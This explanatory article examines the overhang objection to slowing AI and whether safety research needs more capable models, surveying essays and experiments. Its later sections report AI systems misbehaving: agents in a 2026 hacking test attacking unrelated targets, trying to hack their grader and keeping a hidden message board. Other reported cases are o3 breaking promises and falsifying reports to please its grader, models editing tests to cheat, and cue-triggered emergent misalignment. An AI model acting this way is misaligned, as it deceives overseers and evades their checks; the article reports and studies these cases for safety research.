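# Safety research that depends on AI capability, and the overhang objection to slowing AI

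## What is the overhang objection to slowing AI?

The overhang objection is an argument against slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) for the sake of safety. Many of its proponents think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, but still expect a delay to do harm, or at best little good. They argue that researchers learn how to make powerful AI safe mainly by studying and using powerful AI, so a halt would deprive them of what they most need. Meanwhile, a stock of chips and ideas, called the "overhang", would build up. When the halt ended, developers would put the whole stock to use at once, and AI would pass through its most dangerous period faster than if nobody had stopped.

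### Basic terms

Today's leading AI systems are models, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training a model means adjusting those numbers, often over months and on thousands of specialised chips, until the model does well on huge amounts of text, code and practice tasks. Running a model means using the finished version to answer questions or do tasks, which takes far fewer chips. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run experiments and serve users. Researchers often count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

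More chips are one way to get a better model, and better methods are another. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date

A developer with ten times the compute and methods four times as efficient has forty times the effective compute. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates, as a best guess, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all cognitive tasks, would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. A hundredfold increase in physical compute and a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of methods would together be enough, as would more of one and less of the other. A rule that limits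 only training runs therefore leaves part of the progress unrestricted.

The overhang objection is that restraining AI capability can leave the world with less safety progress. Capability progress is growth in what the best AI systems can do, and safety progress is growth in the knowledge and methods that make those systems less likely to cause catastrophe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) discusses safety progress alongside "capability restraint", the ability to steer capability and hold it back when safety requires it. A large part of safety research is alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Safety research also covers guarding against misuse and monitoring systems in use.

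A pause temporarily halts capability progress. A slowdown is any reduction in the rate of that progress, including a pause. Pacing, a term from 2026, means keeping frontier progress slow enough for safety work to keep up, without halting it.

### The dependence claim and the rebound claim

People who invoke overhangs often don't make clear what they want to conclude. In *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, RobertM (2024) distinguishes the conclusion that a pause does net harm from the conclusion that it helps less than a naive estimate suggests.

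The dependence claim is that much useful safety research requires studying or using more capable systems. The rebound claim is that capabilities would advance faster after a delay than they would have without one. RobertM states the stronger version of the rebound claim that the argument for harm needs, in which progress after a pause is so much faster that alignment research is less advanced when AI reaches a given level of capability than it would have been without the pause.

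Both claims appear in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, issued in February 2023 under its chief executive's name (Altman, 2023). Altman wrote that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models". He also favoured reaching AGI soon, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang" and so make a slower takeoff more likely. Takeoff here means the progress from the first AGI to much more powerful successors.

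An invented example shows how the two conclusions differ. Suppose that without a pause, models would keep improving and reach a dangerous level in six years, and safety researchers would gain one unit of safety knowledge in each of those years. If a three-year pause comes first and progress then resumes at its old rate, models reach the dangerous level after nine years. Researchers still gain six units from improving models, plus whatever they learn from the stalled ones during the pause, so the pause can't reduce the total.

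Suppose instead that the backlog shortens the climb after the pause from six years to four. If researchers learn three quarters as much in a year with stalled models as in a year with improving ones, they collect 3 × 0.75 + 4 = 6.25 units. That is slightly more than the six they would collect without a pause, but far less than the 8.25 they would collect if the climb still took six years. If they learn only half as much in a stalled year, the total is 3 × 0.5 + 4 = 5.5, and the pause has done harm. The rebound is the same size in both cases, but the pause does harm in the second because safety research depends more strongly on capability.

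Either claim alone supports much less. If safety research depends on AI capability but progress doesn't rebound after a pause, an early pause gains little, since researchers have little worth studying while it lasts, but they lose nothing later. If progress does rebound but safety research doesn't depend on capability, the rebound reduces the time gained. It could still do harm because abrupt progress is hard on people outside safety research too. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that smoother progress helps governments, standard-setters and auditors prepare for powerful systems.

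The argument that slowing AI does harm also rests on unstated assumptions. RobertM compares capability rising by one point per time step for ten steps with capability held flat for nine steps and then jumping ten points in the last. Many people would prefer the smooth climb because it gives them longer with each stronger model. That preference assumes that danger begins at ten points rather than at seven or two, that the jump recovers all ten points, and that what researchers learn from models below the dangerous level still holds above it. Even if all three assumptions hold, anyone making this argument is claiming that a side effect of the pause outweighs its direct effect, which is more time. RobertM thinks this is sometimes true of policies but a poor default assumption. That seems right, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the rebound is large.

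*Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. The essay contrasts two simplified pictures. In one, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers jump back up to it afterwards. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so everything is delayed by the length of the pause. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere in between but does not say where.

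### Four meanings of "overhang"

Writers use the word for at least four things, and they do not all bear on slowing AI in the same way.

The oldest use of "overhang" concerns spare hardware when the first human-level AI arrives. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) responded to a forecast then common among AI enthusiasts that computers as powerful as a brain would soon be cheap, and that human-level AI would follow within about two decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarised that response. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will need roughly the biggest machine its builders can afford, leaving them little for extra copies. If software is what holds it back, hardware will keep improving beyond what is needed, and once somebody finds the right program, existing machines can run it at great speed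 or in great numbers. A late breakthrough would therefore be more abrupt than an early one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had this scenario in mind when he predicted that the first AI would probably run on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed for human level intelligence" (quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck*, 2011).

An overhang of this kind comes from hard software problems and cheap chips, not from any policy. In 2010, Sandberg even listed deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer hardware, among the conceivable precautions against it, but then asked who would want to do that. One participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, doubted that the spare hardware would exist, finding it surprising that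 builders of a nearly human-level system would have left cheap and helpful hardware unused.

The objection to slowing AI depends on a different kind of overhang, a policy backlog. AI Impacts defines this as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. Suppose a rule caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for some years while companies keep buying chips. If one of them could do a run of 10²⁸ FLOP on the day the rule lapses, the backlog is two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. There can also be an algorithmic overhang, which consists of better training and design methods that researchers have found but not yet applied at full scale. Not every way of slowing AI builds a backlog. According to AI Impacts, slowing the spread of ideas and making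 compute more expensive clearly would not, while a cap on training compute is the central case of one that might.

Some writers use "overhang" to mean the gap between the compute it takes to train a model and the compute it takes to run one. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10,000 chips to train and takes about 8 to run, so the training cluster could run some 1,250 copies at once. By the commenter's rule of thumb, a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the gap widens as models grow. *AI could defeat all of us combined* similarly estimates that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) expects that the hardware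 used to train such a system could run millions of copies.

This gap undercuts part of the 2010 argument. Sandberg's early, gentle scenario assumed that running the first human-level AI would take nearly all the hardware its builders had. If training takes all that hardware but running takes only a small fraction of it, the builders could run a vast number of copies on the first day, however early that day comes. The gap exists whether or not AI development is slowed, so it does little by itself to show that slowing AI is a mistake.

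The last meaning comes from business writing and concerns products that nobody has yet built on existing models. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, describes a "capability overhang" that appears when models improve faster than companies and customers can put them to use. A firm has this kind of overhang if its staff use a model only to draft emails when it could already write much of the firm's software. The overhang shrinks when models improve more slowly, because the people building on them have time to catch up. Thompson suspects that this makes a slowdown commercially convenient for the leading developers. So the claim that "there is already a huge overhang" can be used to argue for or against slowing AI, depending on which kind of overhang the speaker means.

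### From forecasting term to policy objection

For about a decade, people used the term mainly in forecasts of how abruptly advanced AI would arrive. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in 2012, meaning spare hardware, and Bostrom's book introduced the idea to more readers two years later. Few people seriously proposed slowing AI deliberately. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that people who feared extinction from AI should at least consider it, and reported that they had mostly dismissed the idea. The objections it collected included early versions of both claims: that faster work on capabilities makes for smoother progress, and that safety work probably goes best just before the risky systems arrive.

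In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the pause would not cover all AI research and development, or systems already on the market. This narrow scope made the proposal milder but also invited the overhang objection, since companies could keep buying chips and refining their methods during the pause. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* states that a moratorium on large training runs "directly translates to a larger compute overhang".

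By 2024, RobertM noted, people were discussing the risk less. Calls to slow down returned in the summer of 2026, this time from inside the companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recounts that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also called for slower capability progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

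Safety researchers' need for capable systems was once an argument against a pause, but in Amodei's essay it supports spending longer at the present level of capability, now that systems worth studying exist. He writes that a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, and studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

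The rebound claim needs a separate answer, since gaining a year or two helps little if AI progress catches up within months. The worry may also be more pressing than it was in 2023. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. If so, a slowdown that limited training runs but not AI-assisted research could quickly build up a backlog of methods. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thinks that halting AI and then resuming "in a worse position later on" looks like a blunder. He is more open to pacing because it adjusts the speed of development without stopping it.

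Those who want to slow AI disagree about how far to go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons there are the benefits of AI, his belief that developers can build it safely, and the danger of authoritarian states building it first; he does not appeal to overhangs. Lifland (2026) replied on 1 December for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The group thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of only six months, which would limit how many chips and ideas could accumulate. Whether a delay of many years is worthwhile could depend on how large that backlog becomes.

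## Why might safety research need more capable AI systems?

A slowdown can hold back safety research only if researchers need something that faster capability progress would have provided. People who argue that safety research depends on capability cite four such needs: failures that weaker models don't show, realistic systems to test methods on, AI systems that can do research themselves, and evidence alarming enough to change what companies and governments do. Each supports a separate argument, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

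All four appear in some form in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published in the same month as the open letter that called for a pause. The company wrote that it existed largely because it believed safety researchers had to work on frontier models. It conceded that an experimental approach doesn't by itself require frontier models, since small ones might have been enough, but it thought they weren't because large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly as they grow.

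### Four reasons to want stronger models

A model that can't tell when people are testing it can't behave well just for the test, so researchers who study only such models will never see that kind of deception. Anthropic expected some of the worst problems to arise only once AI systems could understand their own situation, successfully mislead people, or devise strategies people can't follow.

A recent example is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026. During a test of hacking skill, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. According to the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI discovered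 only afterwards that models in training had shared what amounted to a message board for months. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, studying them could not have revealed this behaviour.

Small models can partly substitute for more capable ones. Anthropic proposed deliberately training deception or strategic planning into small models that are too weak to do harm, and measuring how the tendency changes with model size. This lets researchers study a failure before it arises on its own, although a trait trained in deliberately may not work like one that emerged without such training.

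Researchers need capable models to test some safety methods, because those methods can't work at all on weak ones. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Both need a model that can spot a flaw in an argument. If researchers try debate on a model that can't, it will fail, and they won't learn whether debate is a good idea.

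Testing a safety method only on weak models can also make it look better than it is. Human checking, for example, may work well on systems less skilled than the checker but fail on more skilled ones. Anthropic compared the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily sees a novice's bad moves but a novice can't see a grandmaster's.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this argument to the US Senate in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023). He added that "nominal access" to large models is not enough for much of the work, and that Anthropic had to develop such models itself. That goes further than claiming that safety research depends on capable models. Safety researchers may need to look inside frontier models and retrain them, but a company could grant outsiders that access, or a government could require it. Researchers also don't need the models to be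 on sale. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of releasing it. The company also acknowledged that safety-minded developers who build frontier models may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones.

Capable models can also do some of the research. Anthropic's safety policy sorts models into levels by how dangerous they could be, and Kaplan described a cycle built into the policy in which the company uses the strongest models at one level to develop safeguards for the next. Models can already take over red-teaming, for example, which is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They can generate such inputs in bulk, and developers can then train the target model to respond better. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has a more ambitious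 plan. His new non-profit, Resolution, aims to have AI systems propose mathematical conjectures about alignment, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs, according to a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*.

Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow", and this is a core reason he puts so much weight on automating their work. He adds that the AI systems doing that work will still need time.

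Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a related argument about defence. He writes that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also warns against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument is strongest when other developers keep advancing, because if everyone slowed down together, the attackers' models would improve more slowly as well.

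The last argument is political, since governments move slowly without compelling evidence of danger and perhaps even with it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Anthropic wrote that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody must produce compelling evidence of it, and the company expected that to require large models.

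The Hugging Face incident seems to have changed minds. By August, thezvi reported, many people had become far more alarmed as details of the shared message board came out. In September Amodei named the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

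The incident was only one factor. AI company employees had already published their letter about pacing, and Amodei's other reason was the speed of recent progress. Relying on such incidents to learn is also risky. Amodei notes that people find this one easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and cost little. A useful warning has to be bad enough to alarm people but mild enough for them to recover from, and nobody can choose how bad the first serious failure will be.

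### How the argument changed sides

In 2023, the claim that safety research depends on more capable AI was mainly used to argue against a pause in AI development. AI researcher Nora Belrose defended it in detail in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She observed that engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first try, and instead rely on a feedback loop in which they evaluate how the system behaves, choose a correction when something is wrong, and make the change. She argued that a pause would break this loop by confining alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, "which we can already align pretty well".

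Users could still trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but Belrose considered this a failure of robustness rather than alignment, since a human assistant who sincerely tries to help can also be fooled. She thought GPT-4 could hardly be better aligned, so researchers without a stronger model would soon run out of mistakes to correct. She also thought alignment and capability research were "almost inseparable", because the methods that made language models better behaved had also made them more useful.

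Belrose's historical evidence came from the last "pause", her term for the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. Belrose wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a leader in theoretical work at the time, later admitted that its efforts had failed. She expected another pause to bring a similar "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

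The comparison is weak evidence about the effects of a pause. Before 2020, very few people worked on alignment, and they had no strong language models. If a pause had begun in 2023, researchers would have had GPT-4, many more colleagues and a long list of experiments to run. A milder version of Belrose's worry still applies, because theories about future systems may get worse if nobody can check them against stronger models for a long time.

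Belrose also used the feedback loop to argue for gradual progress. If capability jumps, researchers have less time to notice and correct bad behaviour, and the new system may outwit both them and every older AI they trust. If it rises gradually, each model is only modestly stronger than the last, and well-tested older models can help align the new one. Belrose expected a pause to end in a jump, so her argument relies on both the dependence claim and the rebound claim. Separately, she objected that a partial pause would push research into countries with laxer rules, and that a global pause would need an enforcer powerful enough to risk permanent tyranny.

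In the "Why Pace?" section of his September 2026 essay, Amodei agrees with Belrose that alignment researchers need systems in which they can see the problem, but he thinks they now have such systems, which they lacked in 2023. Belrose could describe GPT-4 as nearly as aligned as it could be, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, does not describe the models of 2026 that way. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". While known models keep misbehaving, researchers can repeatedly find a failure, change the training, and test again without needing a stronger model.

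The pace of progress has also changed, and Belrose's own reasoning now favours slowing down. She opposed a pause because she expected it to cause sudden improvement later, which would leave little time to evaluate and correct AI systems. Amodei reports that capability is already accelerating without a pause. If so, developers face the shortage of time that she warned about, and slowing down is one way to give them more.

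The value of studying current models does not fully explain why Amodei changed his mind when he did. In January 2026, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* still called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue regardless. That objection was about feasibility, not what researchers could learn. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, an introduction to the French translation of the September essay, attributes the reversal to two developments that Amodei names, AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Although his argument about learning shows why extra time would be useful, his fear of what is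 coming does more to explain why he wants it now.

### Safety research on weaker models

Researchers learned much of what they know about the insides of AI systems from modest ones. Interpretability research uses a model's internal numbers to work out what computations it performs. Anthropic recounted that some of its team first found understandable circuits in image models, then extended the approach to small language models and discovered a mechanism behind much of those models' ability to learn from examples in their input text. Belrose herself stressed that researchers can read and alter everything inside a neural network, which they can't do with a brain. They can do this with small networks as well as large ones. Researchers still need large models to find out whether their tools keep working, but they can invent many of the tools without them.

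Some safety experiments are better done on weak models. Deliberately training dangerous traits into a model, for example, becomes riskier as the model becomes more capable, and Anthropic said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm.

Theoretical safety research depends least on frontier models, though it may need them as assistants. Irving thinks AI companies have neglected theory because tinkering has worked so well for them. Resolution plans to combine mathematics with small experiments meant to reproduce the special problems of overseeing systems smarter than people. Irving doesn't expect a complete proof that an AI system is safe. A useful result might show that one family of training methods works while another runs into a particular obstacle, so companies would know which to abandon. Proof that an approach faces a fundamental obstacle could also justify slowing down.

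MIRI's record is a reason not to expect too much from theoretical safety research. Today's theorists have an advantage over their predecessors because they can see which training methods developers use and can test their ideas on working models. It is unclear whether that is enough to make theory productive.

### Lessons that may not carry over

A more radical objection is that no system people can safely study will teach them what they need to know about a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues that AI is so lethal because "we have to get things right on the first sufficiently-critical try". His colleague Nate Soares compares building safe AGI to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Belrose cites both in support of gradual progress, but their point also weakens her argument. However small the steps in capability, one of them takes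 developers from systems they can correct to a system they can't. Everything they learned before that step came from systems that could not successfully resist correction.

Irving expects a "phase shift" when models pass from human level to well above it. "None of the data you have is on that distribution," he told Reed. He gave an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind project of about 2022. The team's model answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it on some poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horrible racist poems, so its good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task.

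One small model can't show how often this happens, and Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better. But he worries about the consequences of being wrong. When a capability experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again. The Sparrow team could likewise change its data or methods. But a serious alignment failure in a superhuman system might leave nobody able to try again.

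Irving has disagreed with Amodei about this for years. He recalls the two of them sketching out the disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei thought developers could train a model on plenty of good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to generalise.

In 2023, Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios for AI safety might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists, because a model that passes every test may be safe or may only be pretending to be. The company hoped that interpretability would eventually let researchers tell the difference.

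If this objection is right, it weakens the case against slowing AI. Stronger models would teach researchers little about the dangerous ones, so delaying the stronger models for a while would do little harm to safety research. But it also weakens Amodei's case for slowing down, since researchers would learn little from a year or two of studying current models. Irving proposes slowing down now and putting more effort into theory, which can address systems that nobody has built.

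The dependence claim requires models to change enough as they improve that weak ones are a poor guide, but not so much that the last safe model is a poor guide to the first dangerous one. Anthropic stressed sudden changes, which make large models more necessary for research but also make it harder to predict from them how later models will behave. Belrose cited research finding that abilities that seem to appear suddenly grow gradually when measured properly. Gradual growth makes prediction easier, but it also makes smaller models more informative. Proponents can't rely heavily on sudden change to argue that small models are inadequate and then on gradual change to argue that current frontier models are adequate.

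### AI workers speed up both sides

AI systems that can do safety research can usually do capability research too. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time, and researchers do no more safety work between generations than they did before. Whatever AI doesn't accelerate, such as legislation, falls behind.

AI labour speeds up safety research more than capability research only if safety work is easier to automate or receives a larger share of the labour. Current models are best at tasks whose answers are easy to check. These include mathematical proofs about alignment, but also much of capability research, where a benchmark score or a shorter training run shows whether an idea worked. It is much harder to check whether a model has good intentions. Irving thinks people overstate the importance of this gap between checkable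 and "fuzzy" tasks, and that it may not limit AI for long.

The share of AI work that goes to safety research is easier to influence. During a slowdown, a company could assign its models to safety research, and governments could restrict the use of those models in building stronger ones. Amodei now proposes such restrictions for a time after each new model appears. So even if most future safety research depends on AI workers, it does not follow that capability should grow as fast as possible. Even with help from AI, Lifland does not think developers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

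### Needing a level or needing growth

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two ways safety research could depend on capability. Researchers may only need models to reach a certain level of capability, because they can keep learning from models at that level for a long time. Or they may need capability to keep growing, because they can learn only a few things from each generation of models.

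Some safety research only needs models to reach a certain level of capability. Researchers can't test debate, for example, until a model can find flaws in arguments, but once they have such a model they can test debate for years. Slowing progress before that point gains little because it delays the research and the danger together, while slowing it afterwards gives researchers more time for productive work. A slowdown harms safety immediately only when research needs capabilities to keep growing, because researchers then learn less each year from the day it begins. Even then, they may learn as much in total because the danger also arrives later, but that depends on how progress rebounds after the slowdown.

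How much AI systems can contribute to safety research depends mostly on their level of capability. A model that can write the code for an experiment today can still do so next year. Developers who wait to build a stronger model give up the extra work it could do, but they can keep using the models they have.

New failures are different, because researchers may eventually run out of them, though they don't seem close to doing so. OpenAI took months to notice the message board that its own models were using, which suggests that existing systems contain plenty that nobody has looked at. Irving similarly argues that people would keep learning how to use current models commercially even if all new training stopped for ten years. Under a cap on capability, researchers could also train new models of similar strength by different methods and compare how they behave. Nobody knows how long this work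 would last. Amodei describes an extra year or two as valuable, but doesn't suggest that researchers would then run out of material.

Of the different kinds of safety work, testing has the strongest case for needing more capable AI. Developers will need to try some safety methods on models just below the dangerous level of capability, and they can't do that until such models exist. But they can learn from each model before building the next, so the need for these tests is a poor reason to hurry. It is less clear whether political persuasion depends on more capable AI. A single incident may be enough to win support for a slowdown, but that support could fade if nothing alarming followed.

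Belrose's argument requires models to keep getting more capable, because she thought researchers had little left to learn about alignment from GPT-4. Events since then partly support her. The failures that Amodei most wants to study come from models much stronger than GPT-4, and researchers would not have had those models if development had stopped permanently in 2023. The six-month pause that people were requesting would have delayed them by about six months, or less if developers had caught up afterwards. Amodei's argument requires only that models reach a certain level of capability, which he thinks they have. He also wants progress to continue more slowly, so researchers would still get stronger models, but later.

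The claim that safety research depends on more capable models doesn't settle when to slow down, however, because the next generation of models will nearly always be more informative than the present one. In 2028 somebody could dismiss the models of 2026 much as Amodei dismisses those of 2023. A reason to stop building more capable models has to come from the danger they pose. One response is to pause at the last safe moment, when the models are most worth studying. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, interprets Anthropic's conduct as a plan of this sort, in which the company races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then uses its lead over competitors to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

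A company in that position would have the best models yet but almost no time to study them. An earlier, coordinated slowdown would give researchers more time with weaker models. That is a good trade unless the weaker models are much less informative. Researchers can partly measure how much less they learn from weaker models by running the same safety experiments on models of different strengths.

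## What do experiments show about safety research on weaker and stronger models?

Experiments so far give mixed support to the claim that safety research depends on AI capability. Some misbehaviour grows stronger as developers train a model to be more capable, so weaker models are a poor guide to it. But researchers have reproduced at least one important failure in very small models and learned a lot about it from them. AI agents can already do some safety research, mainly on tasks where a score shows whether they have succeeded.

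### Misbehaviour that grows with training

Developers now train models extensively with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

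In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) detected reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They generated two collections of fake memos, news articles and other documents. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished. The team trained one copy of a model on each collection, then gave both copies the same coding task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. A model that mainly follows the grader should break the promise far more often when it believes the grader rewards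 finishing the task.

The team ran this test on two versions of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The versions came from early and late in a single training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

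Højmark and colleagues also gave four versions of o3 false beliefs about harmless points of coding style, such as whether graders prefer single or double quotation marks. Again, the grader's influence grew during training. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, without mentioning the grader, the results changed much less across versions. This suggests that later versions had not only become better at absorbing whatever they read, since that should have made the effects of both conflicts grow.

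This is good evidence that a failure can be faint in a lightly trained model and strong in a heavily trained one. Somebody who tested only the early version might reasonably have moved on to other problems. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was unclear in two of the four main tests of coding style.

The study gives less support to the idea that safety researchers need capability to keep growing. o3 was more than a year old when the paper came out, so a halt to new frontier models in mid-2025 would not have prevented the experiment. The team did need OpenAI's cooperation, because outsiders can't download the intermediate versions of o3.

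Researchers can also strengthen reward-seeking on purpose. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, trained two openly available models on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this training raised the grader's influence on one point of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Outsiders can therefore study reward-seeking without a frontier model, but their findings may depend heavily on which model they choose.

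### Emergent misalignment in large and small models

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) mentions answers claiming that AI is superior and that women are biologically inferior. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

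According to Saxena, later researchers reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller models, with as few as half a billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model that shows the effect strongly, has 671 billion, more than a thousand times as many.

Saxena's own experiments used three models with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters. Saxena trained them on bad medical advice, then asked each one eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as a world leader, and collected 50 answers to each question. Another AI model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. Between 9.5% and 23.5% of the answers were coherent but clearly misaligned.

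Saxena then trained the models on harmful examples that all included an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time when test questions included that instruction, and at most 1% of the time when they didn't. Anyone who tested these models only with ordinary questions would have thought they were fine. Similar cues could also trigger the behavior. One model that learned to misbehave when asked to begin with "it looks like a duck" did the same when the phrase was "it quacks like a duck". Small models were enough to show that a broad failure can go unnoticed until a question includes an innocuous cue, although the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in large ones.

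The original discovery would have been harder to make on small models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 13 models after training on insecure code. The correlation between a model's size and the severity of its misalignment is 0.67, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most of that correlation comes from models with more than 200 billion parameters. Two of the smallest models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, hardly changed.

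One of those two was Llama 3.1 8B, which Saxena also used. When trained on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, it gave misaligned answers at least 9.5% of the time. The two studies measured misalignment differently, but it seems training data can matter as much as model size. If Betley's team had trained only small models on insecure code, they might have seen nothing unusual. Once researchers knew the effect existed, they could look for data that produced it in models small enough for them to study.

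*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight openly available models and finds no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. The two newest models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, were the least susceptible. The correlation in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* becomes strong at 200 billion parameters, and at least four of the eight models were far below that size, so the two results may not conflict. Neither sample is large, and models of different sizes also differ in who made them, when, and with what safety training. Some models also became less coherent after the harmful training, so part of what looks like misalignment may be lost ability.

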